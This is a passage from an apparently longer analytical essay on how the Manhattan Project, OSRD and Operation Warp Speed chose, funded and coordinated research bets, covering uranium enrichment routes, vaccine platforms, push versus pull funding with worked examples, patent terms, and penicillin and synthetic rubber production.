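| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bent a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curved more sharply | Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Tennessee Eastman, part of Eastman Kodak |
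| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps forced uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and lighter molecules passed through slightly faster | K-25, Oak Ridge | Union Carbide |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | In tall pipes with a hot wall and a cold wall, lighter molecules gathered near the hot wall and rose | S-50, Oak Ridge | Fercleve, part of the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson |
| Plutonium | Reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium, and chemical plants extracted it | Hanford, Washington | DuPont |

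Each route had weaknesses. The electromagnetic plant could produce highly enriched uranium, but only in tiny amounts, and its magnets often broke down at first. Gaseous diffusion was expected to produce much more, but it needed a barrier that had millions of microscopic holes and could withstand a very corrosive gas. Construction of the diffusion plant began in 1943, before anyone had a satisfactory barrier.

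The physicist Philip Abelson had developed thermal diffusion outside the Army's programme, for the Navy, which wanted uranium as a fuel for submarines. On its own it was a poor way to make bomb material, because it used enormous amounts of steam and enriched the uranium only slightly. In spring 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested using its output as feed for the electromagnetic plant. Groves approved a full-size plant in June, and part of it was running by the autumn.

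As a result, by spring 1945 the project was running the plants as stages of one process, although it had started them as competing ways of doing the whole job. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to nearly 0.9 per cent. Gaseous diffusion raised it to several per cent and later higher, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment. Even a small improvement in the starting material helped, because the electromagnetic plant then had less uranium-238 to remove for each gram of product.

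The simple formula leaves out this benefit because it counts each bet as a complete solution that either works or doesn't. A route that looks too weak on its own can be valuable if it removes a bottleneck in another. The project could combine routes this way because one authority controlled all the plants and could send material from one to the next. Companies with separate contracts and no common direction would have had much less reason to combine them.

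The plutonium route nearly failed because the planned bomb design would not work with plutonium made in a reactor. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun-type bomb for both uranium and plutonium, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of the material into another. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Earlier samples, made in a particle accelerator, contained too little plutonium-240 to reveal the problem.

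In July 1944 Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun. The best alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a sphere of plutonium rapidly compress it. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had begun working on implosion in 1943, when many colleagues doubted that the inward shock could be made even enough. Oppenheimer now reorganized much of the laboratory around implosion. If it had failed too, the plutonium from Hanford would have been almost useless for a wartime bomb.

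The two materials were a better hedge than the two bomb designs were at first, because uranium and plutonium came from different processes, while the bombs planned for both relied on a gun design until 1944. Once implosion was under way, the project had two largely separate paths to a weapon. The Hiroshima bomb, dropped on 6 August 1945, used uranium and a gun design, and the Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, used plutonium and implosion.

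Neither the uranium path nor the plutonium path looked unnecessary at the start of 1944, when gaseous diffusion had no settled barrier and the plutonium gun was about to fail. One of them can look unnecessary in hindsight because both worked.

### Six vaccines on three platforms

OWS had better information, because drug companies have long records of which vaccines succeed. It chose three platforms that offered different combinations of speed and experience, and backed two companies on each. Its leaders wanted vaccines that could enter large trials in the second half of 2020 and be made in very large quantities.

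An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. Developers can design one within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence. No country had yet licensed an mRNA vaccine, but D'Souza and colleagues point out that companies could build on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses, the delivery of mRNA into cells, and ways of keeping viral proteins stable.

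A viral-vector vaccine uses an altered, harmless virus to carry similar instructions. Developers had more experience with this method, including in work on Ebola. A protein vaccine contains the piece of viral protein itself and an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. This was the most familiar of the three because doctors had used protein vaccines for decades against diseases such as hepatitis B. However, producing the protein takes longer.

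Having two companies on each platform also protected OWS against the failure of a single company. If Moderna had chosen the wrong dose or had trouble in its factory, Pfizer might still have succeeded with the same technology. OWS would have lost both vaccines if mRNA itself had failed, but it would still have had the four on other platforms.

| Company | Platform | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | US authorization in December 2020 |
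| Moderna | mRNA | US authorization in December 2020 |
| Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | US authorization in February 2021, but US regulators limited its use in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca, with the University of Oxford | Viral vector | No US authorization, but EU authorization in January 2021 and wide use abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | US authorization in July 2022, after manufacturing problems |
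| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | No US authorization. The companies changed the formula after weak early results in older adults, and the EU approved it as a booster in November 2022 |

The least proven platform, mRNA, did best. Pfizer and Moderna finished first, and their vaccines became the main ones used in the United States. D'Souza and colleagues report that some experts had put the chances of an mRNA vaccine close to zero, partly because DNA vaccines had disappointed researchers a decade earlier. Protein vaccines had the longest record, but they arrived too late for the first US vaccination campaign. If OWS had chosen only by past success, Americans would probably have waited longer for a vaccine.

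The results also show why extra successes can be valuable, even though the simple formula gives them no value. When doctors found rare but serious side effects from the Janssen vaccine, most patients could take an mRNA vaccine instead.

All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the spike protein on the surface of the original virus. A mutation that changed the spike could therefore weaken all six, and later variants did make them less effective at preventing infection. OWS knew of this risk and could have backed vaccines with a second target, which are harder for a virus to escape. D'Souza and colleagues lean toward defending its choice because a more ambitious vaccine might have delayed the first doses, but they say the question needs more analysis. Still, because all three vaccine platforms depended on the same target, spreading the bets across them gave less protection against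 failure than it might seem.

### Whether six were too few

Several economists thought OWS should have placed more bets. In April 2020, before the programme began, Athey and other economists wrote an opinion article urging the US government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccines. Using a later model based on the vaccines in development in August, they calculated that the best number for the United States was 27. They estimated that backing 27 would have cost about $56 billion and brought an expected benefit of about $302 billion, counting only the benefit of having vaccines three months sooner.

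The benefit of a long list depends heavily on how much those three months are worth. In a simplified version of their model, every company builds enough capacity to vaccinate the whole country. Going from five vaccines to 15 then raises the chance of at least one success from 71 to 86 per cent and adds $124 billion to the expected cost, including bonuses for successful firms. The extra spending pays off if getting a vaccine three months earlier is worth at least $825 billion.

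Athey and colleagues think it is worth about twice that, but their figure comes from estimates of the benefit to the whole world. For the United States alone, D'Souza and colleagues cite a gain of $390 billion with the capacity OWS built and $560 billion with about twice as much. At those values, ten more full-size bets would not pay for themselves through benefits to Americans. Funding 27 vaccines can still be optimal in the full model because the size of the bets varies, with more capacity for the promising vaccines and less for the long shots. The proposal therefore makes more sense as a few large bets and many small ones than as 27 equal programmes.

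The model's basic version also assumes that money can always buy more manufacturing capacity at the same price. In 2020, vaccine companies were already competing for materials and for factories that could fill vials. Another 20 candidates might have slowed the leaders, though candidates on different platforms would have needed somewhat different supplies.

Athey and colleagues give other reasons their recommendation may have been too high. Raising taxes to pay for the programme has costs that their model leaves out. Their estimates of each vaccine's chances may also have been too pessimistic, or officials may have had better information. By their count, five of the six vaccines won authorization in the United States or the EU, a success rate almost three times the highest chance of success for any single vaccine in the model.

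A high success rate is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because successes cluster for the same reason failures do. In the model, a phase 3 vaccine had a 50 per cent chance of success once it was clear that vaccines could work against COVID-19 and that the chosen platforms were suitable. Six such vaccines would produce five or more successes about 11 per cent of the time. OWS may have chosen well, but COVID-19 also turned out to be a fairly easy target for vaccines.

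The loss from stopping early may also have been modest. Athey and colleagues report that half the recommended $56 billion budget would still have produced 91 per cent of the net benefit. That half, $28 billion, is within the range two officials gave for OWS's actual spending, though part of that money went on finished doses. On these figures, OWS probably should have funded more vaccines and capacity, but the first few well-chosen bets brought most of the benefit.

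### Why firms crowd into the same approach

Without government help, companies may not spread themselves widely enough across different approaches, even though each would like to avoid its rivals. The economists Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), whose work D'Souza and colleagues apply to vaccines, explain why. A researcher who joins a promising field gains a chance of winning its reward, but part of that chance comes at the expense of the people already there. Society gains nothing from that part, but the researcher still counts it when choosing a field, so too many researchers may choose the same one.

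Suppose, for example, that three approaches have expected rewards of $50 million, $20 million and $8 million, and that one team is enough to develop each. Teams on the same approach have an equal chance of winning its reward. If there are seven teams, five will choose the first approach and two the second, so that each team can expect $10 million. No team will move to the third approach, because it would expect only $8 million there. Yet four of the five teams on the first approach add nothing, so society would gain $8 million if one of them moved to the third.

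The example is exaggerated, because a second or third team usually improves the chance of success. Another model, in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, includes this benefit and suggests that some duplication is worthwhile when success is uncertain, but that competing firms may still duplicate one another too much.

In the vaccine case, a successful product would earn roughly the same whatever its technology, so companies had good reason to favour the platforms that looked cheapest and most likely to work. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that a public funder should reconsider approaches that firms are avoiding, such as mRNA in 2020, though some will be too unpromising to fund. The funder needs to know what the companies are all working on, which assumptions they share and which plausible approaches nobody has taken up, but it doesn't need to know more than they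 do about which vaccine is best. A funder of alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems act as people intend, would need the same overview of its field.

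## Paying for attempts and paying for results

Once a programme has chosen which projects to back, it has to persuade performers to take them on. Push funding pays for attempts by covering a performer's costs whether or not the work succeeds. Pull funding pays for results, through prizes or contracts to buy a finished product, so a performer that fails gets nothing. OSRD and the Manhattan Project relied almost entirely on push funding, while Operation Warp Speed (OWS) combined the two.

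### No gain and no loss

OSRD wanted universities and companies to lend it their best people at short notice. It settled on a principle the historian Roger Geiger calls "no-loss and no-gain", under which the government would cover the cost of the research and the contractor would make no profit. The contractor did not have to produce a working device. Gross and Sampat quote a description of these agreements as "part contract and part grant".

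The full cost of a research project was hard to calculate because, besides salaries and equipment, each project used part of a laboratory's heating, library and accounts department. A university that recovered only its spending on salaries and equipment would have lost money on every contract. OSRD therefore added an allowance for these indirect costs, or overhead, of 50 per cent of labour costs for universities and 100 per cent for firms. For a project with $60,000 in salaries and $40,000 in equipment, a university would have received $130,000 and a firm $160,000. FYI's *CRS Report* (1994), which summarizes a history by the Congressional Research Service, also bases the university rate on salaries and wages. NBER's *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding* applies the rates to all direct costs, which would have made the payments larger.

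Flat rates were crude, but they let work start without an argument over each contractor's books. OSRD later lowered a university's rate as the university won more contracts, and began paying firms the overhead shown in their own accounts. After the war, OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors and found that about half had received too much for overhead, 40 per cent had broken even and 10 per cent had received too little. So "no gain" was fairly generous in practice. Gross and Sampat see this generosity as deliberate, since OSRD cared more about quick results than about cost and wanted to make it worthwhile for institutions to part with their best staff.

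Overhead payments continued after the war. Universities now negotiate their own rates, based on audited expenses. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) found that these rates average 58 per cent, but that the National Institutes of Health pays an average of 42 per cent.

### Who kept the patents

Several companies refused OSRD's first contracts because of the patent terms. The National Defense Research Committee, which wrote the terms, had kept the sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. It reasoned that the public should own what it had paid for.

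The companies had a reasonable objection. The committee wanted them to move their best people from their own projects to government ones, at cost. Many of the government projects were close to the companies' regular business, so an invention might be a small change to something a company had spent years and its own money developing. Under the committee's terms, the government could license that invention to the company's competitors and refuse a licence to the company itself.

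After long negotiations the committee offered a new clause, which became known as the "long form" because of its length. The contractor had the first right to patent anything it invented under the contract. In return, the government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to make and use the invention for military and national defence purposes. The contractor had to report every invention, and if it decided not to patent one, the government could do so and give the contractor a free licence.

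Most industrial contracts included a clause that gave the armed forces free use of a company's invention during the war and let the company sell it in civilian markets afterwards. The committee had wanted a free licence for every government purpose but failed to get one. Some New Deal Democrats objected that patents paid for by the public would strengthen companies that were already too powerful. Bush replied that companies would not join without patents, and that the free wartime licence was enough to fight the war.

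OSRD kept the original clause, by then called the "short form", for work in which the government supplied much of the equipment and staff. This included the radar laboratory at MIT and the rocket programme at the California Institute of Technology. Medical contracts also used the short form, partly because many medical researchers already disapproved of patents. OSRD started fission research under the long form and switched to the short form once it was clear the work might lead to a bomb.

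Patent terms may have mattered more to some companies than money. Gross and Sampat suggest that the short-form patent clause may have kept many firms in the malaria programme from signing formal contracts. Several leading firms were already trying to synthesize penicillin at their own expense. OSRD gave them unfunded contracts, mainly to make it easier to license patents and exchange information.

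### Government plants and a one-dollar fee

The Manhattan Project needed factories as well as research. No company had a commercial reason to build a plutonium plant, which might never work and would have only one customer. The Army therefore used government-owned, contractor-operated plants. The government paid for the land, buildings and machinery and owned the output. A company supplied the managers and engineers, and the government reimbursed its costs, usually with a fixed fee on top.

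A company that earns a percentage of its costs makes more profit with every extra dollar it spends. A fixed fee removes that incentive, although the company still has little reason to spend less. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the electromagnetic plant, received a fixed fee of $22,500 a month and up to $7,500 more for each of the plant's large groups of magnets.

DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs and a fee of one dollar. According to Groves, government auditors later asked it to return 33 cents because the contract had ended early. DuPont had sold explosives to the Allies in the First World War, and in the 1930s a Senate inquiry had investigated arms makers, including DuPont, for profiteering. The company did not want to face that accusation again, so it took only the token fee and gave up any patents from the work.

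DuPont's sacrifice was smaller than the fee makes it look. The government paid for construction and operation and protected the company against losses and legal claims, which was valuable because the process was untried and used radioactive materials. DuPont mainly gave up the profit its engineers could have earned for it on other work.

Government ownership of the plants also made it easier for the Army to change its plans. When the Army turned competing uranium plants into stages of one process, it did not have to buy out owners or compensate them for lost sales.

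### What Moderna and Pfizer agreed to

OWS dealt with six companies that owned valuable technology and could expect to sell vaccines around the world. Five of them took push funding for research, trials and some manufacturing capacity, according to D'Souza and colleagues. All six signed advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before it exists or is approved. Under these agreements, the government would pay a set price per dose for a set number of doses if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

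The Army's flexible contracts with five of the six companies were other transaction agreements. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on competition, accounting, audits and patents. Most of these rules do not apply to other transaction agreements, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms. This saves time and can let a company avoid the government's usual claims on inventions.

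Moderna, the exception, worked under ordinary contracts. It had never brought a product to market and would have struggled to raise enough money quickly for large trials and factories. In April 2020, a month before OWS began, HHS's office for emergency medical products committed up to $483 million to developing Moderna's vaccine. In July the office committed up to another $472 million to help pay for the final trial. In August the government ordered 100 million doses for up to $1.525 billion, including bonuses for timely delivery.

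Pfizer turned down US development money. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once the FDA had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered them, with an option to buy 500 million more. D'Souza and colleagues presume that Pfizer wanted to keep the government from making claims on its intellectual property. Pfizer could also afford to fund the work itself. Its German partner, BioNTech, accepted up to €375 million from the German government, so the vaccine still had some push funding.

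| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US development money | Up to $955 million | None |
| First 100 million doses | Up to $1.525 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Price per dose | Up to $15.25 | $19.50 |
| Total | Up to $2.48 billion | $1.95 billion |

Pfizer charged more per dose than Moderna, but it carried the risk of failure. With the development money included, Moderna's first 100 million doses cost the government up to $24.80 each. That figure overstates what Moderna's doses cost overall, because the government paid for development only once and later ordered more doses.

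Pfizer's first order was probably too small to justify the investment by itself. In the economists' model, an mRNA vaccine in its final trial had a 21.6 per cent chance of success, which made the contract worth about $420 million on average, before the cost of making the doses. Pfizer presumably thought its chances were better than that, or counted on further sales in the United States and abroad. The contract added to an existing market and would have been a much weaker incentive without it.

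Moderna's development contract included the standard federal patent terms, which date from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. The company can keep title to its inventions, and the government gets a free licence. These terms are close to OSRD's long form, except that the modern licence covers all government purposes, as the wartime committee originally wanted.

### Five candidates at a billion dollars each

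In a draft of their chapter, D'Souza and colleagues use an example to compare the cost of push and pull funding. Five vaccine candidates have success chances of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and each needs $1 billion for development and early manufacturing capacity. They assume for simplicity that a company joins if it expects to get its $1 billion back, and that making the doses costs nothing.

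With pure push funding, the government pays every company's costs:

*5 × $1 billion = $5 billion*.

With pure pull funding, the government pays only the companies that succeed. A company with a 50 per cent chance needs the promise of $2 billion to break even on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance needs $10 billion. If the government offers everyone the same reward and wants all five to join, it has to offer $10 billion. The expected number of successes is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5, so the expected cost is

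*1.5 × $10 billion = $15 billion*.

| Chance of success | Reward needed to break even | Expected payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 40% | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 30% | $3.3 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | None |
| All five | | $15 billion | $10 billion |

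Two-thirds of the money is profit for companies that would have joined for less. Economists call this an information rent, because it arises when companies know more about their own costs and chances than the government does. If the government knew each company's chances, it could offer each one a different reward, and the expected cost would fall to $5 billion. But if rewards depended on those chances, every company would have a reason to understate its own.

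Ahuja, Athey and colleagues recommended a mixture, with push funding for about 85 per cent of costs and pull funding for the rest. In the example, the push payments come to

*0.85 × $5 billion = $4.25 billion*.

Each company still has to recover the other $150 million from its reward. The weakest candidate needs $150 million ÷ 0.10 = $1.5 billion, so the government offers that amount to all five. The expected pull payments are

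*1.5 × $1.5 billion = $2.25 billion*,

and the total is $6.5 billion. Pull funding covers only 15 per cent of the companies' costs but makes up more than a third of the government's expected spending.

Pull funding is so expensive here because of the candidates least likely to succeed. Without the weakest one, the government could offer $5 billion per success and expect 1.4 successes, for an expected cost of $7 billion. Adding that candidate therefore costs $8 billion with pull funding but only $1 billion with push funding. If the candidates are independent, adding it raises the chance of at least one success from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent. That gain justifies spending $1 billion if success is worth at least about $60 billion, but success would have to be worth about $480 billion to justify spending $8 billion. A programme that wants to back many candidates at once will usually need to pay for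 most of them with push funding.

The extra $10 billion is a cost to taxpayers, but it goes to the companies' owners and, unlike an unused factory, uses up no scientists or materials. It still matters if raising taxes harms the economy or if the programme has a fixed budget.

### Weak projects, padded bills and overpaid winners

Push funding is cheapest in the example partly because the government already knows which five candidates to fund and the companies bill it honestly. In practice, a team with nothing at stake can propose a pet project it doesn't expect to work, and the government may fund it instead of a better team it has never heard of. A company can also exaggerate its costs, or charge the programme for expenses from other parts of its business.

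OSRD reduced these problems by choosing contractors whose work its scientists knew and writing short-term contracts that it could decline to renew. These methods did not prevent the excess overhead payments.

A little pull funding can discourage weak projects. In the mixed scheme, each company puts up $150 million and receives $1.5 billion if it succeeds. A team that privately believes it has a 5 per cent chance of success can expect only $75 million back, so it stays out. It would have joined under pure push funding. Pure pull funding would also keep it out, but at more than twice the expected cost of the mixed scheme.

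This protection doesn't stop a team that is wrong about its chances. It also depends on honest accounts, because a company that inflates its bills by about 18 per cent can recover its full costs from the push payments alone.

Pull funding also keeps a company focused on the final goal, because a payment per dose rewards it for making and delivering a vaccine as well as getting it approved. A company paid only for its research costs has less reason to care whether a factory can make the product in quantity.

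A vaccine can be worth far more to society than even a generous price per dose. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that early capacity for COVID-19 vaccines was worth $5,800 to the world per course of treatment, while the United States paid about $40 for the most expensive course. Because of this gap, the market alone gives companies too little reason to hurry. A company may get about the same price for a dose next year as this year, even though the delay can be enormously costly to everyone else.

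A purchase contract doesn't solve this problem unless it rewards speed. Without delivery dates, a company could save money by building a small factory and filling the order slowly. The government can add bonuses and penalties, but a delay may be the fault of a supplier or a regulator. Few companies would accept a penalty as large as the harm a delay can cause in a pandemic. With push funding, the government can pay a company directly to build capacity early.

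Companies that invest their own money also risk losing it if the programme succeeds with a different approach. If OSRD's attempt to synthesize penicillin had worked, the companies' plants for growing it from mould might have lost their value. Gross and Sampat cite a claim that this possibility made companies slower to invest. OWS reduced the equivalent risk by giving each vaccine company its own purchase agreement, so a company did not need to finish first to be paid.

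### Why a prize would not have built the bomb

The government can promise to pay for a result only if it can describe the result in advance. It could do this for COVID-19 vaccines because people knew the disease and what kind of product they wanted, and the FDA could set standards for safety and effectiveness. D'Souza and colleagues argue that pull funding would have been impractical for the Manhattan Project because nobody could have written a similar description of the bomb. The government also wanted only a few specialized weapons, so it could not offer a price per unit for millions of units.

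Uranium-235 and plutonium are easier to describe than a finished weapon, but buying them instead would have been hard because the government did not know how much it needed. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences could say only that a bomb would take between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

A contract for plutonium would have had a worse flaw. It would probably have specified only weight and chemical purity, because nobody yet knew about the plutonium-240 problem. Hanford could have met those terms and still delivered plutonium that was useless in a gun-type bomb. Either the government would have paid for material it could not yet use, or DuPont would have lost its money to a problem it could not have foreseen.

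The sums were also too large for private investors. The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, so a company with an even chance of success would have needed a prize of $4.4 billion to break even on average. It would have had to raise the money in secret, for a product with one possible buyer.

A prize for a finished bomb would also have discouraged some of the most useful work. No company would have built the thermal diffusion plant to win such a prize, because the plant was valuable for supplying the other plants.

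## Sharing know-how and building plants early

Companies usually keep better production methods from their rivals and wait to build a factory until they know a product works. Both habits protect the company, but they cause delays in a crisis. During the Second World War, the US government got the makers of penicillin and synthetic rubber to share methods and build plants early. Operation Warp Speed (OWS) focused on building early, since each vaccine company already had its own technology.

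Companies that build plants early receive only a small part of the benefit. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, at the start of 2021, raising the world's vaccine capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society. At $15 a dose, the increase would have brought the companies about $30 billion in extra revenue, less than 2 per cent of that value.

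Sharing know-how creates a similar gap. If one company tells four rivals how to double their output, patients gain from five better factories, but the company loses its lead.

### Penicillin and the Peoria laboratory

When Howard Florey came to the United States in 1941, his Oxford team was growing the penicillin mould on the surface of shallow liquid in bottles and pans. Each container yielded very little, so the team had to fill more of them to make more of the drug. Officials referred Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which had a fermentation division. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* credits this laboratory with innovations that made large-scale production possible.

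Andrew Moyer, a scientist at Peoria, suggested feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch that was plentiful in the Midwest. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that mould fed this way produced far more penicillin than the Oxford team had ever obtained.

The laboratory also searched for better moulds. According to MIT Technology Review, its staff tested samples from cheese factories and kitchens, and soil that Army pilots had collected around the world. The best mould came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market and made six times as much penicillin as the strain in which Alexander Fleming discovered the drug in 1928. Researchers elsewhere later used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants with even higher yields.

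Peoria's scientists also worked on growing the mould throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface. This was difficult because the mould needed a constant supply of sterile air, and one stray microbe could ruin the whole tank. But a single large tank could replace thousands of bottles.

American industry already had some of the necessary skills. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* points out that manufacturers were growing other moulds in large vats to make acids for food and drink. Pfizer, for example, had been making citric acid from mould since 1919.

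### How the penicillin companies shared and built

In late 1941 OSRD's medical committee arranged meetings between Bush, the Peoria scientists and four companies: Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. The companies were reluctant because they would have to pay for production themselves. Peoria's early results and pressure from the government helped change their minds. Ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, several company heads agreed to combine their efforts with the government and one another.

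Peoria was a public laboratory, so it could give its findings to every company. The companies' own discoveries were more sensitive. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD helped researchers share information without compromising data that a company might want to protect. Such a go-between can be useful even if it never passes on a complete recipe. A company can save months just by learning that a method has failed elsewhere, or that another producer has reached a yield it had thought impossible.

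Penicillin producers probably shared know-how less freely than *Alexander Fleming*, a historical article, suggests. It describes an "unprecedented free exchange of technical information" among more than twenty companies, but Merck, Squibb and Pfizer made their own agreement to pool research in 1942, which did not include the other producers. Sharing was easier than it would have been for a new drug. As Gross and Sampat note, penicillin was a known substance, so companies could hope to patent ways of making it but not the drug itself.

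OSRD gave the companies other reasons to invest. It helped them get scarce equipment and put them in touch with academics who could test their samples. The companies let OSRD organize the clinical testing and at first gave it their penicillin for nothing. Hospitals received the drug free and sent back detailed case reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients. The good results led the armed forces to want more penicillin than small plants could make.

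The War Production Board then organized large-scale production. It considered more than 175 companies and recruited about 20. It gave them technical advice, some funding and priority for building materials, and it controlled who received the penicillin. A government corporation helped pay for some construction. Companies that built with their own money could write off the cost against tax over five years, much faster than usual.

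The companies took a risk by building plants early, as Pfizer did in Brooklyn. In 1943 it bought an old ice factory there and filled it with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, although nobody had yet made penicillin in deep tanks on that scale. The plant opened in March 1944, and Pfizer soon became the largest producer.

American companies made about 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. In June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings, they made 117.5 billion units, enough for well over 100,000 patients. The cost of producing 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

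### The attempt to make penicillin without mould

OSRD's own penicillin research concentrated on making the drug synthetically. Chemists had already learned to do this with other natural drugs, and it would have avoided the problems of growing mould. OSRD brought in nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. The work eventually spread to dozens of American and British laboratories and perhaps a thousand chemists, some of whom promised results within months.

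Chemists trying to synthesize penicillin first had to work out its structure, which they argued about until 1945. The molecule contains an unusual ring of four atoms that breaks easily. Gross and Sampat also list a shortage of penicillin for experiments and poor sharing between the British and American teams as possible reasons the effort failed. OSRD closed the programme once penicillin made from mould was plentiful, and chemists did not achieve a practical laboratory synthesis until 1957.

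The attempt to synthesize penicillin took up skilled chemists' time, used scarce penicillin, and may have slowed investment in the mould-based plants. It was still a reasonable choice in 1941, when nobody knew whether mould could produce enough penicillin for an army. The research also helped chemists in the 1950s develop new penicillins by modifying the natural molecule.

### One recipe for synthetic rubber

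The rubber programme had to replace a material the country already used in enormous quantities. A government lending agency had set up the Rubber Reserve Company in 1940, at first mainly to stockpile natural rubber. On 19 December 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, the company signed an agreement with Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber) to share patents and technical information on synthetic rubber for tyres.

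The agreement settled a commercial dispute. Standard Oil held the American rights to Buna S, a synthetic rubber that the German chemical company IG Farben had developed. Firestone and United States Rubber had accepted Standard's licence terms, while Goodrich and Goodyear had refused them and developed their own rubbers. Without an agreement, each company might have built plants for a slightly different product, and legal disputes over ownership might have lasted for years.

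In March 1942, the companies settled on a common recipe of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Workers mixed the two with soapy water and other chemicals until they joined into long molecules, then separated out the rubber and dried it. Because every plant made much the same product, known as GR-S, any tyre factory could use rubber from any of them. The companies could also share one basic plant design.

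The government financed and owned most of the plants, and companies ran them, as at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Before Pearl Harbor, the government planned to make a few tens of thousands of tons a year. By the spring of 1942, long before the first large plants were running, it had raised the target to about 800,000 tons. The construction programme cost around $700 million.

The largest dispute was over butadiene, which manufacturers could make from either petroleum or alcohol. Oil companies expected petroleum to be cheaper. Senators from farm states wanted the government to use alcohol made from surplus grain, and in the summer of 1942 Congress passed a bill to create a separate agency for this purpose. President Roosevelt vetoed it and asked the financier Bernard Baruch and two of OSRD's founders, James Conant and Karl Compton, to review the programme.

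In September 1942, the Baruch Committee on rubber recommended building the plants already planned, adding some alcohol capacity and putting one official in charge. Roosevelt gave the job to William Jeffers, a railway president. The committee put finishing plants ahead of finding the ideal process, because another redesign would have delayed the whole programme.

Having both routes turned out to be valuable. The petroleum plants were more complicated and competed with aviation fuel for raw materials and equipment. The alcohol plants were quicker to build and ran well above their planned capacity. They supplied more than half the butadiene in 1943 and 1944, though at a much higher cost. Petroleum became the main source after the war.

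| Year | US synthetic rubber output, all types (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 232,000 |
| 1944 | 763,000 |
| 1945 | 820,000 |

Most of the increase came more than a year after the sharing agreement. Know-how alone could not produce rubber in 1942, because the plants were still under construction.

### Whether pooling weakened later research

The economist Robert Solo, who studied the rubber programme after the war, thought the sharing agreement had a serious long-term drawback. A company that improved GR-S had to let its rivals use the improvement, so it could benefit from better rubber but not get ahead of them. Solo argued that companies therefore had little reason to put their best ideas and researchers into the shared programme. They made many small improvements but few major advances.

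Some of the later history fits his argument. The most important advance of the late 1940s was "cold" rubber, which was made at a lower temperature and wore better in tyres. It drew partly on German wartime research. Another advance was a method of adding large amounts of oil to tough rubber, which made the rubber cheaper. One of its main developers, General Tire, had not signed the 1941 agreement.

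However, the evidence does not isolate the effect of the pool. The government owned the plants and bought a standard product, which would have weakened the incentive to innovate even if each company had kept its patents. During the war, reliable production of an adequate rubber was also more valuable than a better rubber several years later. Solo's criticism is most convincing for the years after 1945, when the emergency was over but the government kept control of the industry, not selling most of the plants until 1955.

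A pool with a fixed end date would have met much of his objection. Companies could share what they needed for the crisis and know when they could compete again. They might still hold back a few ideas until then, so the end date should be far enough away to make waiting unattractive.

### Permission to cooperate

Companies that share methods also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against their customers. Exchanging research results is not automatically illegal. But people who meet to discuss production can easily go on to discuss prices, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to avoid even useful cooperation.

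OSRD negotiated antitrust waivers to protect the penicillin companies. A law of June 1942 created a formal procedure for wartime clearances. After consulting the attorney general, the chairman of the War Production Board could certify in writing that a particular action was necessary for the war. Antitrust law did not apply to that action while the certificate was in force. The procedure let companies know what they were allowed to do and kept the Justice Department informed of their actions.

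The government also used antitrust law to make Standard Oil share its synthetic rubber patents. The Justice Department had brought a case over the company's links with IG Farben, and in March 1942 Standard settled it by agreeing, among other things, to license the patents without royalties for the rest of the war. Companies also had to license their penicillin patents to the government, a policy that *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes as effectively compulsory licensing. After the war an international agreement divided the penicillin patent rights among the companies and gave the American and British governments free licences.

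Public suspicion continued despite official approval. In February 1944 a British minister told Parliament that Britain, Canada and the United States were exchanging reports and expert visits on penicillin. The member who had raised the subject replied that the public was uneasy about a possible monopoly, according to Hansard (1944), the official record of debates.

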